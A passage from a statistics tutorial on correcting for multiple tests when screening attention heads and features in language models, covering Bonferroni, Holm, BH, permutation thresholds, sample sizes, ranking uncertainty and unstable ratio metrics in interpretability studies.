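For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that BH controls the FDR under any dependence if the researcher first divides q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 7.96 for 1,600, so applying the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to 1,600 heads at 0.05 means running BH at 0.0063. The table gives the cutoffs for the ten-head example, and asterisks mark the declared heads.

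| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005* | 0.0050* | 0.005* | 0.0017* |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056* | 0.010* | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015* | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020* | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025* | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
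| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Declared** | 7 at 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Benjamini-Yekutieli can be stricter than Bonferroni even though its guarantee is weaker. If the smallest p-value had been 0.002, Bonferroni would have declared that head significant and Benjamini-Yekutieli would have declared none. With 1,600 heads, its cutoff is looser than Bonferroni's only from the eighth-smallest p-value onwards. The sum in the formula guards against an extreme case. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the pattern of dependence that reaches the same bound in a related test as "quite bizarre" and rare in practice. For a screen of heads, the procedure is most useful for checking whether a BH result holds without any assumption about correlation.

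The guarantees of all these rules depend on correct p-values. If the p-values are too small because the researcher treated prompts from one template as independent, the guarantees no longer hold.

### Using the largest statistic

Bonferroni has to allow for every possible pattern of correlation. A permutation method can instead use the pattern in the screen's table of items and heads and still control the family-wise error rate.

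Suppose a head has no effect and its per-item effects are spread symmetrically around zero. An effect of +0.4 on some item was then just as likely to be −0.4. The researcher can therefore imitate a screen with no real effects by reversing signs at random:

1. For each item, toss a coin. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of every value in that item's row.
2. For each component, divide the new mean by its standard error.
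3. Record the largest of these statistics, ignoring the sign.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and find the value that the recorded maximum exceeds in 5% of the draws.

A head counts as a positive if its statistic in the original data lies beyond that value. The screen produces a false positive only when the largest statistic among the heads without effects passes the same value, which happens in about 5% of screens. Reversing whole rows preserves the correlation between heads, since heads that rise and fall together still do so afterward. With templated prompts, the researcher should reverse all of a template's rows together.

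If all heads had identical effects, the largest statistic would behave like a single one, and the threshold would be that of a single test. If the heads were independent, the threshold would be almost exactly the Bonferroni one, which is 4.16 standard errors for 1,600 heads and many items. For normally distributed statistics with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it falls to about 3.86, the Bonferroni threshold for roughly 440 tests. The gain over Bonferroni is therefore modest unless the correlations are high. The method also depends on each head's effects being distributed symmetrically across items. If a head has large positive effects on a few items and small negative ones on the rest, the result is only approximate, though it improves with more items.

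The same coin tosses can give each head its own permutation p-value, but these combine badly with Bonferroni. The p-value is

(1 + number of draws at least as extreme as the data) / (1 + number of draws)

and cannot be lower than 1/(1 + number of draws). With 1,000 draws the minimum is about 0.001, so no head could pass Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.00003 for 1,600 heads, however large its effect. Passing takes about 32,000 draws, and even then only if none of them matches the original data. These draws only rearrange stored numbers and need no further runs of the model, so they are affordable.

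The number of items limits how low the p-value can go, no matter how many draws are used. With n items there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, and each pattern gives the same absolute statistic as its opposite, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, or 0.031 for six items. A head's p-value can pass Bonferroni over 1,600 heads only if the head is tested on at least 16 items.

The method based on the largest statistic mostly avoids the problem because it needs only the 5% point of one list of maxima, which a few thousand draws estimate well. BH also needs fewer draws when many heads have strong effects. If 50 of the 1,600 heads reach the lowest possible p-value, that p-value only has to be at or below 50/1,600 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0016, which takes about 640 draws.

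### Which tests belong to one family?

Every correction depends on m, the number of tests in the family, and no formula determines it. *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* (Sjölander and Vansteelandt, 2019) illustrates this with a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected their grandchildren's deaths from heart disease. The study tested eight combinations of grandparent and sex of grandchild. One had a p-value of 0.04, and the study's title reported that finding. A critic counted 16 further tests in a secondary analysis and corrected for all 24.

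Sjölander and Vansteelandt object that, by this logic, adding enough secondary tests could make any main result non-significant. But if the researcher's intention decides which tests are secondary, two people can draw different conclusions from the same data. They conclude that standard statistical theory gives no principle for choosing. Pawitan and Sjölander add that if the family is all the tests in one paper, researchers could avoid correction by splitting their tests across several papers.

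Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that the purpose of the analysis determines the family of tests, so the choice is not arbitrary. This view is more helpful for a screen, whose purpose is to decide which components deserve further study. The natural family covers every component that could have been selected.

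For attention heads, the family normally includes all heads in all layers. If a researcher announces in advance that only layer 20 of Qwen3-14B is of interest, the family has 40 heads, but if they choose that layer after seeing where the large effects are, the family is still all 1,600. Correcting each layer separately is also too lenient for family-wise control. With 40 layers and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one in the whole model could reach 87%.

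Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that FDR control carries over better from separate families to their union, as long as the families are large and do not consist only of true nulls. Some layers may well contain only true nulls. If only 5 of the 40 layers contain real effects and BH, run layer by layer, finds 10 real heads in them, the other 35 layers would add about two false positives on average, so roughly 15% of the combined list would be wrong.

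Different tasks can reasonably form separate families if each supports its own claim. Pawitan and Sjölander note that researchers scanning genomes apply a cutoff of 0.00000005 to about a million genetic variants for each trait, regardless of how many traits they study. But a claim that a head matters for at least one of five tasks puts those tasks in the same family, because each head has five chances to pass the cutoff.

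Two metrics on the same task, such as probability and logit difference, are usually two ways of answering the same question. The review *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* reports a similar argument from medicine, that several doses of one treatment tested against a common control need a joint correction. A researcher who will count a head as important if either metric gives a positive result should correct for both sets of tests together.

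Analyses that a researcher tried and dropped also count as tests. Someone who runs zero ablation and mean ablation with two metrics each, then reports the version with the clearest results, has run 6,400 tests on 1,600 heads. Collecting more prompts after a disappointing result and testing again also adds to the number of tests. Pawitan and Sjölander consider a researcher who tests 100 observations and adds another 100 if the first result is not significant. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, both tests need a threshold of 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96.

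The choice of family can make BH stricter or more lenient. If the researcher adds ten heads with p-values above 0.05 to the earlier example, the number of declared heads falls from five to one. If the ten added heads instead have p-values below 0.0001, six of the original ten pass. Testing a few plausible heads together with many that are already known to matter therefore makes the plausible ones look better supported than they are.

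Stating the family of tests before running the screen removes most of the ambiguity and lets researchers leave some tests uncorrected. Pawitan and Sjölander note that the lowest p-value in a drug study with ten patient measurements was 0.007, or 0.07 after Bonferroni correction. It would have needed no correction if the researchers had named that measurement as their primary interest beforehand. By the same reasoning, a researcher can use the ordinary 0.05 cutoff to test a single head that an earlier study identified, provided the prompts are new.

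### Corrections in two studies of language models

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, applied hypothesis tests to the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model. Earlier work had assigned roles to heads from their average behaviour over many sentences, with a different scoring method for each role. Pande and colleagues used the same score for every role, a head's average attention to the tokens relevant to that role divided by its average attention to all tokens. The roles were attending to nearby tokens, grammatically related tokens, tokens in the same sentence and the special markers that separate sentences.

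They scored each head on 1,000 inputs and tested whether its population mean exceeded 3. Testing against 3 is better than testing against zero because a positive result then means that the head's preference is strong as well as detectable. They show the scores of one head that averages above 3 on these inputs but does not pass the test.

With 144 heads, four roles and four tasks, they ran about 2,300 tests at the 0.05 cutoff, and they describe no correction for that number. If every head's mean had been exactly 3, about 115 tests would have given false positives, and 90% of the p-values would have fallen between 0.05 and 0.95. Only 1.8% of them, or about 41, fell in that range. That suggests around 46 borderline cases, with two or three false positives among them, so a correction would probably have changed few of their conclusions. A screen for small effects on 60 prompts would have many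 more doubtful cases than this one, which looked for strong preferences with 1,000 inputs.

The second study, *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026), did apply corrections, but to groups of questions instead of components. It tested whether models reason step by step without being told to. Its score is positive when a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt is closer to its behaviour when told to reason than to its behaviour when told to answer directly. The study computed this score for each combination of two versions of Qwen3-4B, four sets of 50 questions and two software set-ups, 16 tests in all.

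Seven of the 16 tests were significant at 0.05 before correction, and the same six remained significant after Holm and after BH. The seventh came from single-step arithmetic, a control task expected to involve no hidden reasoning. Its p-value was 0.046, which Holm adjusts to 0.46 and BH to 0.105. The other six had p-values of about 0.001 or less, low enough to stay significant under either correction.

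Singh and colleagues "group tests by their claims, not by convenience". The 16 main tests form one family. Another 24 tests, which drop one ingredient of the score at a time, form a second family, and all 24 survive Holm. They also recomputed the score with each of the 63 possible combinations of its six ingredients. On a set of school mathematics problems, between 84% and 90% of the combinations were significant before correction, depending on the model and software. Holm reduced the range to 65–84%, and BH left it unchanged. When 53 of 63 tests pass at 0.05, BH's cutoff at rank 53 is 0.042, only slightly below the uncorrected threshold. BH would be far stricter in a screen where only a few heads out of 1,600 have real effects.

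The authors add that correction changes no estimated effect and only makes it harder to declare a result.

### The case against correction

Some scientists reject corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known argument for this in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He pointed out that each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false positive "whether one or one billion are examined". Correction lowers that chance only by making real effects easier to miss. He argued that it also assumes a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. He thought researchers should pursue leads that may turn out wrong rather than risk missing important findings.

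His point about single tests is true, but the reader of a screen sees only the heads that passed. In the earlier example with 100 real effects among 1,600 heads, each head with no effect has a 5% chance of passing, but a head that passed has a 48% chance of having no effect. Someone deciding which heads to study needs the second figure, which rises as real effects become rarer.

Bonferroni limits the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, as Frane points out, so Rothman's argument about the universal null hypothesis misreads what corrections assume. His argument has some force for language models, since hardly any head has a population mean effect of exactly zero, which, taken literally, would make false positives almost impossible. But a head with a tiny positive effect can still appear to have a negative one by chance, and Bonferroni limits this error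 too. With two-sided tests at an overall level of 0.05, the chance of making even one such error is at most 2.5%.

Greenland and Hofman call making no formal adjustment "wildly impractical in large-scale searches". Experience in genetics supports this. According to Pawitan and Sjölander, researchers spent roughly two decades testing individual candidate genes for complex diseases, and few of the findings replicated in later studies. When whole-genome scans arrived, geneticists accepted a Bonferroni cutoff, even though it meant missing many real effects, because there were too many leads to follow up.

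Greenland and Hofman are almost as critical of Bonferroni. They consider it justified only where real effects are very unlikely and a false positive is far worse than a missed effect. They prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together and use what the components have in common to improve each estimate. In a screen, such a model would typically pull the noisiest averages towards those of similar heads.

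How strictly to guard against false positives depends on how the list will be used. If a researcher will measure every listed head again on new prompts, a false lead wastes little computation, and Rothman's advice to tolerate some is reasonable. If the list itself is the published finding, its errors can mislead readers. An uncorrected list is easier to judge when the researcher states how many false positives to expect. Ninety heads out of 1,600 at the 0.05 cutoff is hardly more than the 80 expected by chance alone, while seven out of ten in the small example is far more than the 0.5 expected.

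## How many items does a corrected screen of many heads need?

To win back the power that a stricter cutoff costs, a researcher has to measure more items. Under Bonferroni, the sample-size formula for a single test still applies, with α/m in place of α:

n = ((z for α/(2m) + z for power) / d)²

In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, a defence of the correction from Spotify's team for online experiments, Schultzberg (2026) counts this "single substitution" among the correction's practical advantages. For 1,600 heads, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.16 standard errors. At 80% power, the sum in the formula rises from 2.80 to 5.01 and its square from 7.85 to 25.1, so the screen needs about 3.2 times as many items as a single test.

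The table gives the number of items needed for 80% power. Its last three rows correspond to the heads of GPT-2 small, the heads of Qwen3-14B and the features in one of the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries.

| Tests | Threshold in standard errors | d = 0.5, formula | d = 0.5, t-test | d = 0.2, formula | d = 0.2, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 31 | 34 | 196 | 199 |
| 144 | 3.58 | 78 | 85 | 488 | 495 |
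| 1,600 | 4.16 | 100 | 109 | 626 | 636 |
| 16,384 | 4.67 | 121 | 133 | 759 | 770 |

The table gives the power for each head separately. If eight heads each have d = 0.5 and their results are independent, a screen with 100 items finds all eight 17% of the time. A screen needs about 148 items to find all eight 80% of the time.

Bonferroni is notorious for low power when tests depend on each other, according to *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (2026). But if every pair of heads has a correlation of 0.5, using the largest-statistic threshold of 3.86 instead only reduces the number of items needed from 100 to 88.

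### Why the effect size matters more than the number of heads

The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of heads tested. The area under a bell curve beyond z standard errors shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−z²/2), so making that area ten times smaller raises z² by only about 4.5, whatever its starting value. After adding the term for power, each tenfold increase in the number of heads adds about 5.3/d² items, which is 21 items at d = 0.5 and 133 at d = 0.2.

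Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, worked out this relationship for genetics, where a study may test a million variants. They found that the number of items needed for one test has to be multiplied by about

1 + 0.68 × log₁₀(number of tests)

for 80% power. The multiplier depends on the number of tests, the cutoff and the power, but not on d or on what the researcher is measuring. Most of the cost comes early. Going from one test to ten takes 70% more items, while going from one million to ten million takes only 13% more.

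The multiplier for 1,600 heads is 3.2, so a screen with 100 items has the same power for each head as a single planned test with 31 items.

The effect size affects n much more than the number of tests does, because n depends on 1/d². Screening 16,384 features instead of 1,600 heads raises the number of items by 21%, and a drop in d from 0.50 to 0.45 raises it by 23%. A researcher who restricts the search in advance to one layer of 40 heads needs 66 items instead of 100. Raising d from 0.50 to about 0.62 would give the same reduction. Choosing prompts on which the effect is more consistent is one way to do this, but the conclusion would then apply only to prompts of that kind.

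An example from genome scans shows the same pattern. According to *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, a study of a variant that multiplies disease risk by 1.4 needs 5,270 cases at one cutoff and 6,160 at a cutoff about 15 times stricter. If the variant multiplies the risk by 1.6, the study needs only 2,550 cases at the first cutoff.

Increasing power also takes a smaller proportional increase in items when the screen is large. Going from 80% to 90% power takes 34% more items for a single test but only 18% more for 1,600 tests, because the high threshold accounts for most of the sum in the formula.

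### What correction costs when the number of items is fixed

With 20 items, a head with d = 0.5 has a population mean 0.5 × √20 = 2.24 standard errors from zero. That is slightly above the threshold for one test but far below the 4.16 needed for 1,600 tests.

| Tests | Power if the standard deviation is known | Power of a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 56% |
| 144 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 1,600 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
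| 16,384 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

If 100 of the 1,600 heads had an effect of this size, the corrected t-test would detect about one of them. That head would also look much stronger than it is, because with 20 items a head passes only if its sample mean exceeds 1.21 sample standard deviations, more than twice the true value of 0.5.

Estimating the standard deviation raises the significance threshold more in a corrected screen than in a single test. With 20 items, using the t distribution instead of the normal raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.09 for one test, but from 4.16 to 5.42 for 1,600. Among 1,600 heads, a few are likely to have estimated standard deviations that are far too low by chance, and the threshold has to be high enough to exclude them.

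*Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) gives a formula for this penalty. Let L be the natural logarithm of the number of tests divided by the number of items. When the number of tests is very large, Bonferroni almost always detects effects above a certain size and almost always misses those below it. The dividing line is:

- d² = 2L if the standard deviation is known
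- d² = e^(2L) − 1 if the researcher estimates it

The two lines are close together when L is small. With 1,600 heads and 100 items, they are at d = 0.38 and d = 0.40. With 20 items, they are at d = 0.86 and d = 1.04, and the gap widens quickly with even fewer items.

With 60 items, as in *A Implies B*, a t-test of one head with d = 0.5 has 97% power, but only 28% after Bonferroni correction for 1,600 heads. The loss matters less with thousands of items, because the smallest detectable effect is then tiny with or without correction. Under a normal approximation, increasing the number of items from 20 to 2,000 lowers that effect from d = 0.63 to 0.06 for a single test, and from 1.12 to 0.11 for a corrected screen of 1,600 heads. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) makes the same argument about health research. In large samples, effects big enough to matter often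 pass the threshold with or without correction, but the loss of power can be severe in small and medium-sized trials.

### Why BH needs fewer items when more heads have effects

Because BH's cutoff rises with the number of heads that pass, the chance of detecting one head depends on how many others have effects.

Suppose a share s of the heads have real effects, all with the same d, and the screen has 80% power. At a cutoff c, the heads with real effects contribute 0.8s to the fraction that passes, and the rest contribute c(1 − s). BH sets the cutoff at q times the fraction that passes, so:

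c = q × (0.8s + c(1 − s))

Solving for c gives:

c = 0.8s / (1/q − 1 + s)

Putting this cutoff into the sample-size formula gives the number of items. At q = 0.05 it is:

| Share of heads with real effects | Heads out of 1,600 | BH cutoff | Items for d = 0.5 | Items for d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 0.00042 | 76 | 477 |
| 5% | 80 | 0.0021 | 61 | 384 |
| 10% | 160 | 0.0042 | 55 | 343 |
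| 20% | 320 | 0.0083 | 48 | 303 |
| 50% | 800 | 0.021 | 40 | 249 |

The total number of heads does not appear in the equation for c. If 1% of 16,384 features have real effects, BH still needs about 76 items at d = 0.5, while Bonferroni needs 121. This approximation works when many heads pass, but if only one or two heads have effects, BH needs about as many items as Bonferroni.

Simulated t-tests in *A new multitest correction (SGoF) that increases its statistical power* follow this pattern. With 40 observations per test and no correction, each real effect had about a 73% chance of being detected. In a screen of 1,000 tests, a Bonferroni-type correction detected about 6% of the real effects, whether they made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the tests. BH detected about 19%, 28% and 39%, respectively. With 10,000 tests, the Bonferroni-type correction detected only 2%, while BH's detection rates hardly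 changed.

A screen with very few items has low power even with BH, because few heads pass and the cutoff stays strict. In the example with 20 items and d = 0.5, BH's power would be about 36% if half the heads had real effects and 12% if a tenth did. If only 1% did, it would be about 3%, the same as Bonferroni's. These figures are for a known standard deviation, so a t-test, which has to estimate it, would have less power.

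This dependence makes a BH screen hard to plan. Schultzberg points out that researchers rarely calculate the required sample size because it depends on the unknown share of true null hypotheses and on how the test statistics vary together. The share of heads with effects is also one of the things a screen is meant to find. A cautious researcher can plan for the number of items Bonferroni requires, since every head that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under BH at the same level.

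### What 100 reasoning traces can detect

The clinical coding study is a real case with 1,600 heads. Saha Roy gave Qwen3-14B a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes with each discharge summary, and the model reasoned in writing before answering. It wrote each code one character at a time. For N18.9, it first wrote the letter N, which stands for a broad clinical area, and each later character narrowed the choice.

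The 100 reasoning traces come from 94 patients and contain a median of 19 first-letter choices each. At each choice, the study measured or estimated how much mean-ablating each head reduced the model's preference for the chosen character.

Saha Roy took each head's average effect within a trace and subtracted its average effect at positions where the model was not choosing a code. A t-test on each head's 100 resulting values gave a p-value, and BH corrected for the 1,600 heads. Bootstrap p-values were too coarse to use here and produced 13 discoveries in a check on pure noise. Six patients contributed two traces each, but averaging those pairs first hardly changed the main results.

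An early phase of the project tried to find a set of heads for each document, using a different score that Saha Roy later abandoned. That score compared the direction of a head's output with a direction fixed in advance. At a 10% false discovery rate, BH selected no heads for the median document. The sets from the two halves of a document's code mentions had a median Jaccard index of 0.000, so they typically shared no heads. Even the head that appeared in the most documents passed BH's strictest cutoff in only 2 of 100 documents.

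Such a search would be difficult with any score because there are so few events. The strictest BH cutoff at 10% is 0.1/1,600 = 0.0000625. In a t-test on 19 independent events, a head reaches that cutoff only if its mean is at least 5.2 standard errors from zero, or 1.2 sample standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true d would need to be about 1.4. The cutoff would be looser if many heads passed, but with 19 events that would require many heads to have very consistent effects.

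A comparison using the later, causal measure points in the same direction. Saha Roy copied the outputs of eight heads into another patient's text, where the model had chosen a different letter, and measured how much of the original choice returned. For first letters, the eight heads that ranked highest over all traces restored 0.67 of it, while the eight that ranked highest on the document's own choices restored 0.45, even though the test used that same document. For later characters, which provide about 70 choices per document, the heads from the document's own ranking restored more, 0.59 against 0.48. When Saha Roy ablated the heads instead, those from the two first-letter rankings removed almost the same share of the model's preference.

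Pooling the traces gives a much more sensitive test. With 100 traces and 1,600 heads, a Bonferroni-corrected test has 80% power to detect an effect of d = 5.01/√100, or about 0.50. Using the t distribution instead of the normal approximation raises this only to 0.52.

BH did better because so many heads passed. For first-letter choices, 429 heads passed with positive effects and 546 with negative ones, 975 in all. If these came from one family of two-sided tests, the p-value cutoff was 975/1,600 × 0.05 = 0.030, or 2.16 standard errors. The smallest effect detectable with 80% power was therefore (2.16 + 0.84)/√100, or about 0.30. It is still about 0.3 if the study tested each direction separately. A single uncorrected test could have detected an effect of 0.28 with the same power. If only ten heads had passed, BH's cutoff would have been about 0.0003 and the smallest detectable effect 0.44.

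### Why ranking heads takes more items than detecting them

A list of 975 heads, 61% of those in the model, is too long to study head by head, so a researcher will want the ones with the largest effects. Ranking the heads depends on the differences between their effects, which can be much smaller than the effects themselves.

Suppose heads F and G have mean effects of 0.50 and 0.45 logits, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the effects correlate at 0.5 across items. A Bonferroni-corrected screen of 1,600 heads needs 100 items to detect F and 124 to detect G. The difference between the two heads' effects on an item has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. A single planned test of that difference needs 7.85/0.05² = 3,140 items. With 124 items, F would rank above G only about 71% of the time.

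For other pairs with equal standard deviations, the number of items depends on the gap between the means and on the correlation:

| Gap, in standard deviations | Items, correlation 0 | Items, correlation 0.5 | Items, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 | 196 | 39 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 785 | 157 |
| 0.05 | 6,279 | 3,140 | 628 |

These numbers apply to one pair chosen in advance. To establish that F has the largest effect of all, the researcher has to compare it with the 1,599 other heads. With a Bonferroni correction for those comparisons, distinguishing F from G takes about 10,000 items. Ranking all the heads requires comparing about 1.28 million pairs, which raises the number of items needed to distinguish F from G to about 16,000.

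With few items, heads that have no effect can also outrank heads with real effects. If every head has a standard deviation of 1 across items, the largest sample mean among 1,600 heads without effects is typically about 0.74 with 20 items, well above a real effect of 0.5. With 100 items it is about 0.33, so a head with a real effect of 0.5 will usually exceed all of them. Separating two nearly equal real effects takes far more items than separating real effects from noise.

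In the clinical coding study, the fifth- and sixth-ranked heads have mean effects of 0.16 and 0.14 when the model distinguishes a code from a similar one that it named earlier. Their 95% intervals, from 92 traces, are 0.14 to 0.19 and 0.13 to 0.16. Both means are more than ten standard errors from zero, so both heads would easily pass even a Bonferroni correction over 1,600 heads. Their order is much less certain. Establishing a gap of 0.02 would take roughly 400 traces if their effects are uncorrelated, and about 225 if the correlation is 0.5. Both figures are rough because the published means are rounded to two decimals.

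Other gaps in the same ranking are much clearer. The first head has a mean of 0.64 and the second 0.36, with intervals that do not overlap. The gap between the seventh head, at 0.12, and the eighth, at 0.05, is also large compared with the uncertainty. The data therefore support the top seven as a group better than they support the order within it. For a claim about a set of heads, the important gap is between the last head included and the first left out. A researcher who fixes the size of the set in advance, such as at eight or forty, may include some heads and leave out others that are nearly equal to them.

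Genetics has the same difficulty with lists of top genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets totaling 1,372 samples and repeatedly selected genes that predict the course of the disease. With 600 samples, independently selected lists overlapped by only 16.56% on average. Yet with 300 samples, the outcomes predicted from different lists agreed 94.61% of the time. That would happen if many genes carried nearly the same information, so that small differences between samples determined which ones were selected.

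## How can a few items drive a reported mean effect?

Head C in the six-item table had the largest mean because three of its items had effects of 1.8 or more. In a larger sample, an even smaller share of the items can account for nearly all of a head's mean.

Suppose a researcher measures head H on 50 prompts and finds an effect of 0.02 on 48 of them and 5 on the other two. The mean is (48 × 0.02 + 2 × 5) / 50 ≈ 0.22, and the two extreme prompts contribute 91% of it. The median is 0.02. On the same prompts, head J has an effect of 0.10 on half and 0.20 on the other half, so its mean is 0.15. Ranking by mean puts H above J, although J has the larger effect on 48 of the 50 prompts.

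Ranking the heads by the t statistic, which is the mean divided by its standard error, reverses the order. Head J has a t of 21. Head H's effects have a standard deviation of 0.99, which gives a standard error of 0.14, a t of 1.57 and a p-value of 0.12.

### Why one extreme item gives t = 1

Take n items, with an effect of x on one of them and zero on all the others. The mean is x/n. The squared deviations from the mean add up to x² − x²/n, or x²(n − 1)/n, and dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of x²/n. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by √n:

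standard error = √(x²/n) / √n = |x| / n

The mean and the standard error have the same magnitude, so t is 1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative, regardless of the size of the effect or the number of items.

The same algebra covers a head with an equal effect on k of the n items and no effect on the rest:

t = √( k(n − 1) / (n − k) )

With two such items out of 50, t is 1.43. Head H's t is slightly higher because its other 48 effects are all a little above zero. If its two extreme effects were 500 instead of 5, the mean would rise to 20 but t would fall to 1.43. To pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 cutoff, the head would have to act on at least 4 of the 50 prompts, and to pass Bonferroni over 1,600 heads, at least 16.

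An extreme item can also hide a consistent effect. If one of head J's effects of 0.10 were 5 instead, its mean would rise from 0.15 to 0.25, but t would fall from 21 to 2.6. The head would fail any correction for 1,600 tests, even though the extreme effect has the same sign as the other 49.

### Rare items that the sample misses

A t-test usually gives a cautious result when the sample contains the extreme items, but it can give a badly wrong one when the sample misses them.

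Suppose a head lowers the logit difference by about 0.05 on 98% of prompts and raises it by 2.45 on the other 2%, so its population mean effect is zero. A sample of 100 prompts contains none of the rare ones 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). All 100 effects are then close to −0.05, the standard error is tiny, and the head passes any significance threshold. An uncorrected test would therefore give a false positive about 13% of the time instead of 5%. A Bonferroni-corrected test would do so just as often, although its intended rate for one head among 1,600 is 0.003%. If 100 heads behaved like this, the corrected screen would report about 13 of them.

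Adding prompts reduces the problem only slowly. With 400 prompts, the head passes whenever the sample contains fewer than two of the rare prompts, which alone happens 0.28% of the time, about 90 times the intended rate.

In *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?*, Fan, Hall and Yao studied this problem for gene measurements, where thousands of tests may share a sample of 8 to 50. They proved that t-tests keep roughly the intended error rate as long as the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of items. Beyond that point, the error depends on the data's skewness, or how much longer one tail of the distribution is than the other. With 1,600 heads and 100 items, the natural logarithm of the number of heads is 7.4 and the cube root of the number of items is 4.6. The theorem concerns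 growth rates and sets no cutoff for a particular screen, but this comparison gives little reason to trust the t-test's error rate when effects are strongly skewed.

The same condition applies to many cutoffs looser than Bonferroni's, though Fan and colleagues note that the approximation works better in practice with a looser cutoff. BH therefore has the same weakness, but it is less severe when many heads pass.

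They found that a bootstrap can handle more tests, because the limit depends on the square root of the number of items instead of the cube root. The researcher subtracts a head's mean from its effects, draws new samples from them with replacement, computes t for each sample, and uses those values to set the threshold. For 1,600 heads, this takes a very large number of draws per head, as permutation p-values do. The bootstrap also cannot fix the example above, because it draws only from prompts in the original sample.

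### Ratios with a small denominator

Many studies report an effect as a fraction, such as the share of the intact model's logit difference that disappears when a head is disabled. This makes prompts with different logit differences easier to compare, but it creates extreme values when the intact model's difference is near zero.

Suppose that disabling a head lowers the logit difference by 0.4 on each of ten prompts. On nine of them the intact difference is 4.0, so the head accounts for 10% of it. On the tenth, the model gives the two answers nearly equal logits, with a difference of 0.02, so the head's share is 2,000%. The average of the ten shares is 209%, although disabling the head lowered the difference by the same amount on every prompt. If the tenth difference had been −0.02, the average would have been −191%.

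A few reasoning traces drove the mean effect in the clinical coding study. Ablating the top eight heads removed 62% of the model's preference for a code's first letter in the median trace, but 30% at the 10th percentile and 179% at the 90th. A share above 100% means that the ablation reversed the preference. Saha Roy reports medians because the share is unstable in the few traces where the preference before ablation is close to zero. The upper tail is heavier for the later characters of a code, where the model's preference was below zero at 15% of the choices, compared with 6% for first letters.

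The study's other main measure, the share of a choice restored by copying the heads' outputs into another patient's text, was much steadier. For the same eight heads, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 between the same percentiles. Saha Roy had excluded every choice where the denominator was below 1. This removed 0.5% of first-letter choices, but 29% of choices between a code and a similar one named earlier. A minimum denominator stabilises the ratio, but the result describes only the prompts on which the model had a clear preference to restore.

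Dividing after averaging avoids most of the problem, because prompts with an intact difference near zero then have little influence on the share. In the ten-prompt example, the mean effect is 0.4 and the mean intact difference is 3.6, so the share is 11%.

The choice between these two averages has affected how researchers evaluate circuits, which are sets of components and connections that they believe carry out a task. A common score for a circuit is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and several scores were extreme outliers. The paper argues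 that a good circuit's scores should vary little between prompts, since otherwise scores far above 100% may cancel out scores below zero in the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the source of the extreme scores. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness share from 1, so 0 is perfect. The share's denominator is the change in the model's output between two matched prompts, such as one that calls for a singular verb and one that calls for a plural verb.

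Scores may have varied between prompts because a circuit built from averages over many prompts fits some of them badly. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each prompt pair, with a target of 826 connections in GPT-2 small. The scores still varied widely. Most pairs from one template scored well, but one had an unfaithfulness of about 20. That pair's unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 at some larger sizes, so adding connections could make the score far worse.

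They then compared each score with its denominator. The worst scores tended to come from pairs on which the full model's output hardly changed, even though the absolute gap between the circuit's output and the model's tended to be smaller on those pairs. In a hypothetical example, if the model's output changes by 0.002 and the circuit's by 0.042, the gap is 0.04 and the unfaithfulness is 20. If the model's output changes by 0.40 and the circuit's by 0.30, the gap is larger, at 0.10, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.25.

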